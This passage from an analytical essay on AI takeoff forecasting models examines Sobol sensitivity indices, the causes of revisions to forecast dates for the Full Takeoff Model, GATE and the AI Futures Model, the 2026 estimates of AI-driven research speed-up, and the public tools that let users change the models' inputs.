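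Efficiency progress alone accounts for 0.45 of the variance, and the other five inputs together account for 0.24. The remaining 0.31 comes from interactions between efficiency progress and the other inputs. The individual indices of those five inputs add up to only 0.16, so the other 0.08 of their joint index comes from interactions among them. In total, interactions account for about 0.39 of the variance.

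The total index of efficiency progress is 1 − 0.24 = 0.76. For a yes-or-no output, this can be expressed as how often the answer changes when inputs are redrawn. Redrawing all six inputs would change the answer about 50% of the time, redrawing only efficiency progress 38%, and redrawing the other five while keeping efficiency progress fixed about 27%.

Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would still leave considerable uncertainty, equal on average to that of a forecast of 16% or 84%, compared with the current forecast of 49%.

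Tadepalli also sorted the draws by efficiency progress. An explosion occurs in 0% of the slowest fifth and 85% of the fastest fifth, and the assumed ranges explain both figures. In the slowest fifth, efficiency progress is below about 0.66 and research labor growth is never below 0.64, so the efficiency condition almost always fails. In the fastest fifth, efficiency progress is above about 1.29 and research labor growth is never above 1.15, so the efficiency condition always holds. The roughly 15% of draws in the fastest fifth without an explosion are those in which the capability condition fails.

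### What a yes-or-no output does

Much of the interaction comes from the form of the output. The logarithm of the efficiency returns is log e − log g, a plain difference, so it has no interactions at all. Its variance is the sum of two parts:

- Efficiency progress has a log standard deviation of 0.40, which gives a variance of 0.40² = 0.16.
- Research labor growth is log-uniform from 0.64 to 1.15. That is a width of 0.586 in logs, which gives a variance of 0.586²/12 = 0.03.

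Efficiency progress therefore supplies about 85% of the variance and research labor growth about 15%.

The indices change if the output is whether the number exceeds 1, rather than the number itself. If both logs are roughly normal and the chance of exceeding 1 is about one half, an input with a share v of the log-variance has a first-order index of (2/π) · arcsin(v). The indices become 0.65 and 0.10, and interactions account for the remaining quarter of the variance. The interactions arise because research labor growth, within its plausible range, can change the answer only when efficiency progress is near the threshold.

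A yes-or-no output also discards the size of the result. A draw with returns of 1.01 counts the same as one with returns of 2.2, though progress would accelerate far more slowly in the first.

First-order indices are even less informative about rare outcomes. If an outcome requires two independent inputs to both be in the top tenth of their ranges, it happens 1% of the time. Each input then has a first-order index of 0.09, and their interaction accounts for 0.82 of the variance. A modeler studying something like Forethought's 12% chance of ten years of progress in four months should therefore report total indices as well.

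### How the assumed ranges set the ranking

Efficiency returns are proportional to e and inversely proportional to g, so raising e by 10% raises them by 10%, while raising g by 10% lowers them by about 9%. The capability formula contains g but not e, so by the equations alone, research labor growth (g) is the more influential input. Its index is nevertheless a quarter as large as that of e, entirely because of the spread assumed for each input.

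Doubling the log-range for research labor growth, to between 0.48 and 1.54, quadruples its log-variance to about 0.11. This raises its share of the log-variance of the efficiency returns from 15% to about 42%. The table also gives approximate indices for an explosion, calculated by treating the logarithm of the capability returns as normally distributed. With the original range, this approximation reproduces Tadepalli's 0.45 and comes within 0.01 of the index for research labor growth.

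| Output | Original range: efficiency, labor | Doubled range: efficiency, labor |
|---|---|---|
| Log of the efficiency returns | 85%, 15% | 58%, 42% |
| Whether an explosion occurs | 0.45, 0.10 | about 0.25, about 0.33 |

With the wider range, research labor growth becomes the most important input to whether an explosion occurs, because labor growth affects both conditions. The wider range is plausible. The top of the original range, 1.15, comes from counting experiment compute as a research input, but Tadepalli set the bottom by mirroring the top around the central value, without separate data. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow at only 0.21 a year, below even the doubled range.

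The spread for efficiency progress, by contrast, may be too narrow. Tadepalli's 0.40 is a weighted average of the uncertainty within each of four sources, and it leaves out the disagreement between them. Their estimates run from 0.09 to 1.17. If each draw picked one source at random according to its weight, the log-variance would be about 1.0 instead of 0.16, and efficiency progress would account for about 97% of the variance of the efficiency returns.

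The advice to measure efficiency progress first is therefore well supported if the sources disagree that much, and less so if hiring is a poor measure of research input. A Sobol index shows which measurement would most reduce a particular modeler's uncertainty. Another modeler using the same equations with different input ranges could reasonably fund a different measurement.

*Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (Hart and Gremaud, 2018) presents a way to test how much the distributions matter without new model runs. The method reweights the existing draws to represent a slightly different distribution and recomputes the indices, searching for the change in distribution that would move an index most. Reweighting can't create draws outside the original range, so testing the doubled range above would take a new sample.

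### Why σ scores so low

The elasticity of substitution (σ) can decide the outcome in other models, but its first-order index here is 0.02. One reason is that σ in Tadepalli's model concerns tasks and affects only the capability returns. Those returns exceed 1 in 85% of draws, so σ can seldom change the outcome.

Even in this model, the first-order index of 0.02 understates the effect of the elasticity σ. Tadepalli does not report total indices for individual inputs, but a rough calculation from the published distributions gives about 0.15 for σ. The elasticity matters when the efficiency condition holds and the capability returns are near 1, but a first-order index also averages over all the draws in which neither is true. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli advise checking an input's total index before fixing it to simplify a model.

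The bigger reason is that the elasticity between experiment compute and labor isn't among the six inputs, so it can't receive any share of the variance. Suppose a coin flip, independent of the six inputs, decides whether a shortage of experiment compute blocks an explosion. An even chance is crude but defensible, since Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of this elasticity fall on opposite sides of 1. The share of draws with an explosion then falls from 49% to 24.5%. The coin flip gets a first-order index of 0.32, and the index of efficiency progress, previously the largest, falls from 0.45 to 0.15.

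### Inputs that move together

The usual interpretation of Sobol indices requires independent inputs. Suppose an output is the sum of two normally distributed inputs with equal variances and a correlation of 0.5. Each input has a first-order index of 0.75, because learning one reveals something about the other, but a total index of only 0.25, because someone who knows the other input already knows part of this one. The first-order indices add up to 1.5, so they can't be read as shares of the output variance, and the gap between the two kinds of index no longer measures interaction.

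Tadepalli justifies independent draws on the grounds that the inputs come from unrelated data sources, but the software share and efficiency progress both depend on the rate of algorithmic progress. The software share s is that rate divided by the sum of that rate and the growth of training compute. The central value of 0.46 uses an algorithmic rate of 1.27 a year. Using 0.99 instead, a figure that also enters the estimate of efficiency progress, lowers s to 0.40. Faster efficiency progress should therefore come with a larger software share. The effect on the results is probably small, because the condition on efficiency progress usually fails anyway when that progress is slow.

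Correlation between inputs is a larger obstacle for the AI Futures Model. *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) explains that the parameters for how quickly AI improves at coding were deliberately correlated with those for how quickly its research taste improves. Partly for this reason, early automation and fast takeoff tend to occur in the same runs. Of the runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a taste-only feedback loop stronger than the one in the *AI 2027* model, compared with 17% of all runs. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model has the same problem, because its sampling also correlates inputs.

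One remedy is to treat linked inputs as a single group. The coding and taste parameters of the AI Futures Model could share one index, which would be valid if the group were independent of the other inputs. Tadepalli's 0.24 for five inputs is a group index. A group index doesn't show how much each input in the group contributes.

The total index is also useful when inputs are correlated. Hart and Gremaud interpret it as the error, relative to the output variance, from approximating the model as well as possible without that input. A small value still means a modeler can drop the input without losing much accuracy.

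### The models without an analysis

No variance-based study of the Full Takeoff Model, GATE or the AI Futures Model appears to have been published. First-order indices for the Full Takeoff Model could be estimated from the 10,000 samples in Epoch AI's Monte Carlo analysis, without running the model again. For example, to approximate the index of the effective FLOP gap, someone could sort the samples by the gap, split them into 20 groups of 500, and divide the variance of the groups' average takeoff lengths by the variance of all 10,000 takeoff lengths. Lo Piano and colleagues describe a smoother version of this calculation that also needs no new runs. Because some inputs are correlated, the indices would show how much learning each input would reduce the variance on average, but they would not divide the variance into separate shares.

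Total indices would need new runs, which should be manageable for the AI Futures Model once the linked parameters are grouped. GATE would be harder, because every failed search for an investment path would look like a real effect of the inputs. A modeler could instead analyze a fast statistical approximation fitted to the successful runs, as long as the failures don't cluster in an important region of the input space.

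GATE, the model by Erdil and colleagues, lets users change the frictions that slow new investment and the physical limits on hardware efficiency, among other inputs. Neither has a counterpart among Tadepalli's six inputs, so a variance-based analysis of GATE could also show whether efficiency progress remains the most influential input in a model of the whole economy.

The analysis can also include the choice of equation. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in the *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about parameter values. A modeler could test this by adding an input that selects the equation for each run, such as one for steady growth of the time horizon or one for accelerating growth. The index for this input could be compared directly with those of the numerical inputs, though it would also depend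 on the probability assigned to each equation.

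## What moved the published forecasts

Developers and users of takeoff models have revised them several times and published the new forecast dates. These revisions show which assumptions have mattered in practice. Some changed the input data (measurements or trends fitted to them). Others changed judgments (numbers someone chose without measuring them directly). The rest changed the model's structure (its equations and code, including bugs).

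| Revision | Milestone | Change in date | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model, 2023 to early 2025 | Full automation | 2040 to about 2030 | Input data and judgment |
| *AI 2027* model to AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Superhuman coder | January 2027 to December 2031 | Structure |
| AI Futures Model, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 to mid-2028 | Input data |
| AI Futures Model, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Slightly earlier | New structure, with little net effect |
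| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can replace all human AI researchers | End of 2028 to some time in 2027 | One new estimate |

The April and November dates are Daniel Kokotajlo's. Other members of the group started from later ones.

### The Full Takeoff Model with newer inputs

Davidson's best-guess run of the Full Takeoff Model reached full automation in about 2040, compared with a Monte Carlo median of 2043. The AI Futures Project notes that compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had expected. A rerun in early 2025 changed two inputs but kept the same equations.

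One input that changed was the growth rate of effective compute, which rose from about 2.5-fold a year to about 12-fold. Epoch AI had found that training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year and that algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year.

The other change cut the compute needed for full automation from 10^36 operations to about 2 × 10^32. The rerun started from the AI of late 2024, which took the equivalent of about 10^27 operations to train. In a METR test of research engineering, the best models scored about as well as people given four hours, and the rerun assumed that such models could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% automation takes 6 factors of ten more compute, so going from 2.5% to 100% takes a little over 5.

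The 2.5% is a judgment, but the result does not depend heavily on it. Raising it from 1% to 10% lowers the requirement by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or 17 months of progress at the new growth rate.

| Inputs | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The effects of faster growth and a lower requirement can't simply be added together, because a lower requirement leaves less time for faster growth to save. Faster growth brings the date forward by about five years if the modeler changes it first, but by only three or four if the modeler lowers the requirement first. Any breakdown of a forecast's shift into parts can depend on the order of the changes. The rerun's headline date of 2030 is later than 2028 because it averages three scenarios, which also let compute growth slow down.

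The new inputs changed the date of the transition far more than its length. The transition from AI that can automate a small but significant share of the economy to full automation shrank from 4 years to 2 or 3.

### From the AI 2027 model to the AI Futures Model

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence and that their median dates were somewhat later. Comparing the models behind the forecasts is therefore more informative than comparing against the year in the scenario's title.

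With every input at its median, the older model forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027 if time horizons accelerated and in September 2028 if they grew exponentially. The AI Futures Model forecast one in December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year gap between January 2027 and December 2031.

| Change | Delay | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons at an 80% success rate grew more slowly than expected | 0.6 years | Input data |
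| Other parameter estimates | About 0.4 years | Judgment |
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | About 2 years | Structure |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | About 1 year | Judgment |
| Experiment compute added as an input to research | About 1 year | Structure |

Changes to the model's structure account for about three years of the five-year shift in the forecast, and new measurements for only 0.6 years. The group says its modeling improvements changed its views more than the new evidence did. The 0.6-year figure depends on which measurement the modeler uses, and it leaves out the strong result of a new model, Claude Opus 4.5, at a 50% success rate.

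The two-year item reflects both an omission and an overly optimistic curve. The older model left out diminishing returns, so if AI doubled the pace of software research, software improved twice as fast forever. With the new model's median β of 0.315 and otherwise steady growth in research input, a permanent doubling of research speed eventually makes software 2^(1/0.315), or about 9 times, as efficient as it would have been, and that ratio then stops growing. At Tadepalli's rate of efficiency progress, a ninefold gain is worth about 2.4 years.

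The older model also gave AI too much influence on research in the years before the superhuman coder. The interpolation bug that titotal found explains about half of that excess. The rest came from deliberately choosing an interpolation method that was more optimistic than the new model.

The November 2026 evidence suggests that AI was already speeding up research much more than the corrected model had allowed. This makes the lower estimate of how much AI helps before it can do all the coding look much less secure. Adding diminishing returns was still right, because leaving them out was a mistake regardless of the forecast date that resulted.

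### Adjustments on top of the model

The forecasters adjust the model's results using their own judgment before publishing a forecast. In December 2025, the model's median date for the Automated Coder with Eli Lifland's inputs was late 2030, while Lifland's own forecast was mid-2032. So judgment applied afterward added about a year and a half, more than any single item in the table above except the two-year one.

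Lifland moved the model's timeline later mainly because the model may contain unknown mistakes and because training data, which it doesn't represent separately, may run short. Lifland had made a similar correction to the *AI 2027* model, moving the arrival of a superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030, and by late 2025 thought the later date looked better. For takeoff, Lifland adjusted toward faster progress, raising the chance of going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%. The model leaves out AI's effects on chip research, chip production and the wider economy, all of which could shorten a takeoff.

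In December, Kokotajlo's intuition was that the Automated Coder was less than five years away. The model gave later dates, and Kokotajlo mostly deferred to them, keeping the median but widening the range on both sides.

Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, turned a similar adjustment into explicit rules in August 2026. Each simulated takeoff gets a maximum length, chosen with equal probability from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. With 25% probability, it also gets a minimum length of six months, to allow for research steps that can't run in parallel. These rules are guesses about structure missing from the model.

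### Two updates in 2026

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had revised its tests and measured new models, and the fast trend in time horizons had continued. Based on this data, Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time of the horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon required for the milestone from 3 years to 1, a judgment based on how impressive he found Claude Opus 4.6.

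By a rough calculation, the data on doubling time account for about three quarters of the shift. With a starting horizon of one hour, steady doublings and 2,000 working hours in a year, Kokotajlo's old numbers give a wait of 69 months. The shorter doubling time cuts this to 50 months, and the lower requirement then cuts it to 44. The published shift was smaller, about 18 months, probably in part because the model's horizon growth accelerates.

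METR (2026) warned in January about the model's sensitivity to that acceleration. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added methods based on coding uplift and revenue to the one based on time horizon. The forecasts barely moved because all three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views. Lifland had also looked at the results of a simplified uplift model before choosing inputs for the full one.

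Other changes in August affected takeoff more than they affected dates. A forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research suggested that AI's research taste was improving faster than Lifland had assumed, so Lifland raised two inputs. The table combines each forecaster's inputs with the December medians for everything else. The last column is the ratio b, which is below 1 if taste alone can keep shortening the time research speed takes to double.

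| Forecaster | Rate at which AI's taste improves | Top researcher's taste relative to the median | Implied b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.21 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 1.07 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 | 0.89 |

Three people using the same equations have estimates on both sides of the threshold for an intelligence explosion driven by research taste. Their disagreement is still mostly a matter of judgment, because an evaluation of research taste has only just begun to narrow it.

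### The November 2026 update

The November forecasts start from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that progress at Anthropic had doubled in pace and that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a speed-up of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, which matches the one Lifland and colleagues use.

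That number is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times, which implies an AI contribution of 1.2 to 2.4 times by the same calculation. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outside modelers can't recompute the estimate.

#### Which parameters changed

Lifland and colleagues did not change the assumed distributions of the model's parameters. But keeping only the runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up effectively changes those distributions, because the matching runs have unusual parameter values.

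Suppose the present speed-up depends on the sum of two independent, normally distributed inputs with the same spread, and the observed speed-up is at the 96th percentile of the model's predictions. In the runs that match the observation, the average value of each input is at about the 89th percentile of its original distribution. If one input has twice the spread of the other, its average moves to the 94th percentile and the other's only to the 78th. The inputs with the widest assumed ranges therefore account for most of the adjustment, whether or not they caused the mismatch.

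In the AI Futures Model, the runs that remain after filtering usually have AI whose research taste already matched a median human researcher's in September 2026. The taste inputs are therefore the clearest example of parameters that filtering shifted. But filtering only selects among runs of the model's existing equations. If an equation is wrong, filtering selects odd parameter values that offset the error in the filtered runs, and the forecast is still affected by it.

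#### One estimate, several dates

The group compared the filtered model with simpler extrapolations. The milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered to a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
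| Research taste, extrapolated at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Gain in research speed per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Speed-ups that staff report, extrapolated exponentially | Mid-2028 |

These dates span more than a year, and the methods differ in structure as well as data. The filtered model gives the earliest date partly because it lets automation speed up further progress. Most of the simpler methods leave out this feedback and still give dates in 2027, so the shift doesn't depend on it.

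Adding one more data point also makes the filtered model's date later. If runs must match a speed-up of 1.2 in May as well as 1.7 in November, the gain above 1 has to double about every 3.3 months between the two. Runs that only had to match November typically grew faster.

Before November, the group had also checked its forecasts against the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. In August, the speed-up of research was far behind the other measures, but in November it was five months ahead of the scenario. A reversal that large is a reason to wait for a second independent estimate before treating 1.7 as settled.

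#### Objections to the new dates

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should have moved earlier but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%. Mowshowitz also thinks many people were reacting late to what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their pace. If so, part of the November shift in forecasts corrected old judgments.

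Tadepalli disputes the 1.7 itself in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but not faster growth in experiment compute. A model by Ryan Greenblatt implies that doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli expects Anthropic increased experiment compute, because more productive researchers can make good use of more experiments.

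Tadepalli also doubts the speed-ups that staff report, which reached 12-fold in informal polls at Anthropic. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use frontier AI instead of an older model. Tadepalli calculates that this implies overall progress is only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast, but expects the true figure to be somewhat higher.

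Multiplying this by the 1.24 from experiment compute gives about 1.4, near the bottom of METR's range. The two explanations affect the forecast differently because a company can't keep doubling its experiment compute relative to trend for long, whereas help from AI should grow as AI improves.

Another objection is to how the AI Futures Model treats the step from automated AI research to AI that matches top experts at nearly every cognitive task, which it models as a further stage of the same process. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) splits research taste into two skills. One is finding small experiments whose results hold up at larger scale, which AI can practice with clear feedback. The other is judging whether a measured gain has real value, which is much harder to check. If both skills improve by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, top-expert AI arrives in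 June 2027. If the second improves by only 0.5 standard deviations, the date moves to February 2029.

This 20-month difference comes from a new part of the model and a judgment about one number in it. METR's evidence does little to show which rate is right because, as Lorica points out, much of it comes from tasks with clear answers.

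## Interactive tools for changing the assumptions

Three of the models have public websites where anyone can change the inputs, rerun the simulation, and see how far the forecast date moves. The result still depends on equations and starting values that the user did not choose.

### What each website offers

The website for Davidson's Full Takeoff Model has a "playground" where users can enter inputs and see graphs and summary tables of the results. The playground has presets, such as Davidson's best guess. Epoch AI also published four reports on the site: a Monte Carlo simulation with 10,000 samples, a second one with a lower training requirement, a ranking of the inputs, and a side-by-side comparison of several scenarios.

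GATE's sandbox covers the whole economy. Epoch AI documents 35 inputs for it, from the compute needed for full automation to the rate at which households discount the future. Users can also turn on add-ons that change the equations, making investors doubt that AI will ever automate every task, stopping people from moving to new tasks when AI takes over their old ones, or lowering research spending because investors don't capture all of its benefits.

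The AI Futures Model's website has five sliders on its front page for the inputs that affect the results most. The other inputs are under "Advanced Parameters", which also has checkboxes for turning off parts of the model. Since August 2026, a menu has offered three ways to set the Automated Coder milestone: coding uplift, the time horizon or AI company revenue. Lifland and colleagues also link to a much smaller app that extrapolates coding uplift from three inputs. With Kokotajlo's medians, it gives a date of May 2028.

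### A session with the Full Takeoff Model

When the Full Takeoff Model came out in 2023, Kokotajlo urged readers to spend ten minutes with it. He suggested going through the five or ten most important inputs and changing only the ones they had an opinion about. He started his own session from the best-guess preset, which reaches full automation in about 2040.

| Input | Preset | Kokotajlo's value |
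|---|---|---|
| Compute to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks | 10^36 operations | 3 × 10^29 |
| Returns to software research | 1.25 | 2.5 (optional) |
| Effective FLOP gap | 10,000 | 100 (optional) |

With these values, AI automates 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and the explosion comes in mid-2028. Almost two years earlier, Kokotajlo had written a story about how he expected the next five years to go, and the simulation was close enough to it that he tentatively adopted the result as the story's continuation. His median for the training requirement was already 3 × 10^29 when he wrote the story, so he had not picked that value to produce the date.

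The first two percentages are fairly close to later estimates. The early-2025 rerun of the model assumed 2.5% for the AI of late 2024, and the midpoint of Kwa's range for January 2026 is 37.5%. But those estimates are also judgments, and the modelers may not count tasks in the same way.

The change to the gap matters because AI could do a fifth of all cognitive work after training with 3 × 10^25 operations if the requirement is 3 × 10^29 and the gap is 10,000. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Gemini Ultra, a 2023 model, was trained with more than that, about 5 × 10^25. A gap of 100 raises the threshold to 3 × 10^27.

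GATE makes this adjustment automatically because its users enter the gap as a share of the distance, in orders of magnitude, between today's largest training run and full automation. The default share is 55%, which gives a gap of 5.9 orders of magnitude at GATE's default requirement of 10^36.5. A requirement of 3 × 10^29 would give 2.1, almost exactly what Kokotajlo entered by hand.

Lowering only the training requirement also reduces the number of AI workers that the compute for one training run could supply. One commenter objected in 2023 that companies would need huge numbers of chips to run AI workers. The reply was that, at the default settings, training general AI takes about 13 orders of magnitude more compute than running it for one human working year. If the compute needed to run it stays at its default and the training requirement falls to 3 × 10^29, the compute for one training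 run would supply about 3 million working years instead of 10 trillion. That would still be an enormous research staff, but less than a thousandth of the world's labor force. The objection is therefore stronger at Kokotajlo's settings than at the preset.

### Tracing a disagreement to its source

The sites can show whether a disagreement comes from a single input. In December 2025, the AI Futures Model gave a median date for the Automated Coder of late 2030 with Lifland's inputs and 2029 with Kokotajlo's. Lifland thought the milestone required a time horizon of about 130 years, while Kokotajlo thought it required 3 years. If both start from a one-hour horizon and a first doubling of 5.5 months, and each doubling takes 8% less time than the last, the 3-year horizon arrives after 45 months and the 130-year horizon after 53. This input could therefore explain most of the difference between their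 dates. If every doubling took 5.5 months, the two horizons would arrive 30 months apart.

Other disagreements are more complicated. *A compute based framework for thinking about the future of AI* gave transformative AI a 2% chance before 2030. A reader pointed out in the comments that the Full Takeoff Model's more aggressive Monte Carlo simulation gave full automation about a 28% chance by then. Their median training requirements, 10^32 and 10^31 operations, differed by only a factor of ten, and the reader doubted that this explained much. At the model's original growth rate for effective compute, about 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes two and a half years. The two milestones are also defined differently, so part of the disagreement may not be about AI progress.

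By August 2026, the three AI Futures forecasters disagreed more about late dates than about early ones. These are their forecasts for the Automated Coder, including adjustments they made outside the model:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
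| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

In the three-input app, changing a single input would move Kokotajlo's median from May 2028 to Lifland's January 2030 only if the doubling time rose from 5 months to 9.7, present uplift fell from 2 to 1.06, or the uplift required for the milestone rose from 20 to almost 300. These values are all far from Kokotajlo's estimates, so the gap probably comes from several smaller differences, along with Lifland's adjustments for model errors and data shortages.

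#### Finding out why a setting matters

A user can also learn how a setting works by reaching the same result in different ways. Kwa noticed that raising the factor for how much easier each time horizon doubling gets, from 0.90 to 1.00, lengthened the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence from 2.7 years to more than 4. This was surprising because the time horizon is supposed to matter only before the Automated Coder arrives.

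One developer guessed that the setting lengthened takeoff by delaying its start, since the model's compute grows more slowly in later years. *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* describes how the developer tested this by using different settings to reach similar start dates.

| Settings changed | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth factor of 0.99 | January 2040 | March 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
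| Present doubling time of 9.5 months | December 2039 | February 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| Longest horizon requirement, growth factor of 0.95, doubling time of 6 months | August 2040 | November 2044 | 4 years 3 months |

The takeoffs are almost equally long, which supports the guess. The developer added that these settings might also change how gradually AI automates coding, but thought slower compute growth probably had the larger effect.

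Forecasters can also use the adjustable inputs to compare their assumptions. After one forecaster compared their own dates with Lifland's and Kokotajlo's, a reader of the AI Futures Project's April update asked for that forecaster's median value for each input. Such a list would show where forecasters' assumptions differ even when their dates agree.

### The pull of the starting values

When the AI Futures Model came out, its website opened with Lifland's median inputs, and a note on the page identified them as his. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror implied that the date shown was Kokotajlo's view, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The group later changed the default to Kokotajlo's settings to reduce the confusion.

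The default probably also explains why switching to steady exponential growth gave Kokotajlo a date of 2034 but gave a website user 2042, since that user had most likely started from Lifland's inputs.

Starting values also go out of date. A reader who loads the Full Takeoff Model's old preset and changes only the inputs they have opinions about will keep its low growth rate for effective compute, which *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* revised sharply upward.

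Suggested ranges can have a similar effect. GATE's range for the training requirement is 10^33 to 10^41 operations, but the early-2025 rerun of Davidson's model used 2 × 10^32, which is below that range.

### Assumptions without a slider

Users can change the numbers in an equation much more easily than the equation itself. Kwa asked why the AI Futures Model gives fixed shares of compute to training, experiments and AI coders instead of finding the best split. A developer replied that the team had not had time to look into it and expected other things to matter more. The best split is also hard to define. For example, a company that wanted the most capable model at the end of the year would use all its compute on experiments and then switch entirely to training.

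GATE does calculate the best split, but as a result, its simulated investment in the first years can differ a lot from what companies spend today. Compute for training also falls to zero once AI has automated every task, because training has almost no other purpose in the model. Epoch AI warns that GATE probably makes poor predictions close to full automation and afterward.

GATE's optional add-on for doubtful investors uses a fixed rule to update their beliefs. In Epoch AI's example, investors start with a 50% chance that AI can automate at most half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it can automate at most 80%, and a 20% chance that it can automate everything. When automation passes one half, GATE splits the ruled-out 50 percentage points equally between the other two possibilities, giving 55% and 45%. Standard probability theory would keep those two in their original ratio of 3 to 2, giving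 60% and 40%, so GATE's investors become slightly too optimistic about full automation.

Kokotajlo himself doubts the AI Futures Model's link between early automation and fast takeoffs. He suspects late takeoffs could be extremely fast, because companies would have built up vast amounts of compute by then. A user who shares this view can't express it by choosing a later date.

Lifland and colleagues found two more hidden assumptions in August 2026. The code had attributed today's pace of progress to people alone, which would have made forecasts too early as AI's contribution grew. The forecasters also had not agreed on what their dates meant. The supplementary material implied that they allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some had assumed none. The forecasters now predict what would happen if progress went as fast as technically feasible.

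GATE's solver can also fail, so an odd result may not come from the user's assumptions. Failure is especially likely when a user sets an input to an extreme value.

### How users have responded

Kwa found the AI Futures Model impressive but its number of inputs "a bit overwhelming", because he had to trust whoever had estimated them. He couldn't find all the equations or variable definitions in one place, and had the AI model Claude compile a summary. A developer pointed him to the sensitivity analysis, the five main sliders and the checkboxes, and offered to consider making tables of every equation and symbol. Kwa felt he understood the model decently only after talking to two people at the group's office for about an hour. He later built a smaller model, and METR's note on it says that complex models can be more accurate but also harder to understand and more prone to overfitting.

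Kwa also wanted the graphs to update in about a tenth of a second instead of a full second. The developers explained that this would be hard because a remote server solves the equations. Using fewer time steps would help, but the graphs of very fast takeoffs already looked jagged.

Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement had mixed reactions. A physician compared the model to the prognostic models doctors use to support decisions, and praised its explicit assumptions. An investor said well-educated friends gave up on the group's work because of its acronyms and unfamiliar terms. Although the tool was built to show uncertainty, one reader lost some trust in the forecasters because the expected date had moved from 2027 to 2031, and asked for smaller milestones that could be checked sooner.

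These comments come from people who chose to write them, so they can't show whether using the sites makes forecasts more accurate. A randomized experiment could measure part of the effect. Researchers could ask visitors for a forecast, give half of them Lifland's starting values and half Kokotajlo's, and ask again after they used the model. If the two groups ended up far apart, the starting values would be influencing beliefs more than the visitors' own judgments were. Testing accuracy would take longer, because researchers would have to wait for the forecast milestones.

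### What a better tool would include

A better site would let users choose equations as well as numbers. The AI Futures Model offers a choice of three methods, but only for the Automated Coder milestone. A site could also offer two curves for research taste, or two rules for how the returns to research decline, and plot the results together. Users could then give each version a probability and see the combined forecast.

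Users could also vary several inputs at once. Five sliders with three positions each have 243 combinations. At one second per run, a server could calculate them all in about four minutes, store the results and show any of them immediately. To let users enter ranges instead of single values, the server could store the runs from a large Monte Carlo simulation and give more weight to those that match the user's beliefs. Linked inputs, such as the training requirement and the gap, would need to move together.

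Stored runs would also let users test their settings against new data, as Lifland and colleagues did in November 2026. The speed-up they were matching had less than a 4% chance in the model, so keeping only the runs that match it would leave fewer than 400 of 10,000, and the earliest tenth of the dates would come from fewer than 40. A site with this feature should show how many runs remain, so that users know when a forecast depends on very few.

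GATE most urgently needs an automatic check for solver errors. After every run, the site could rerun the model with the small input change that Epoch AI recommends and flag any result that changes sharply, including results that looked plausible.

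## When a simulation says more than its assumptions

A takeoff simulation is informative when nobody could have predicted its output without running it, which can be true of one output and not another from the same simulation. Critics argue that these simulations only restate their assumptions as numbers. In a strict sense this is true of any model, since every output follows from the equations and inputs.

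### The charge

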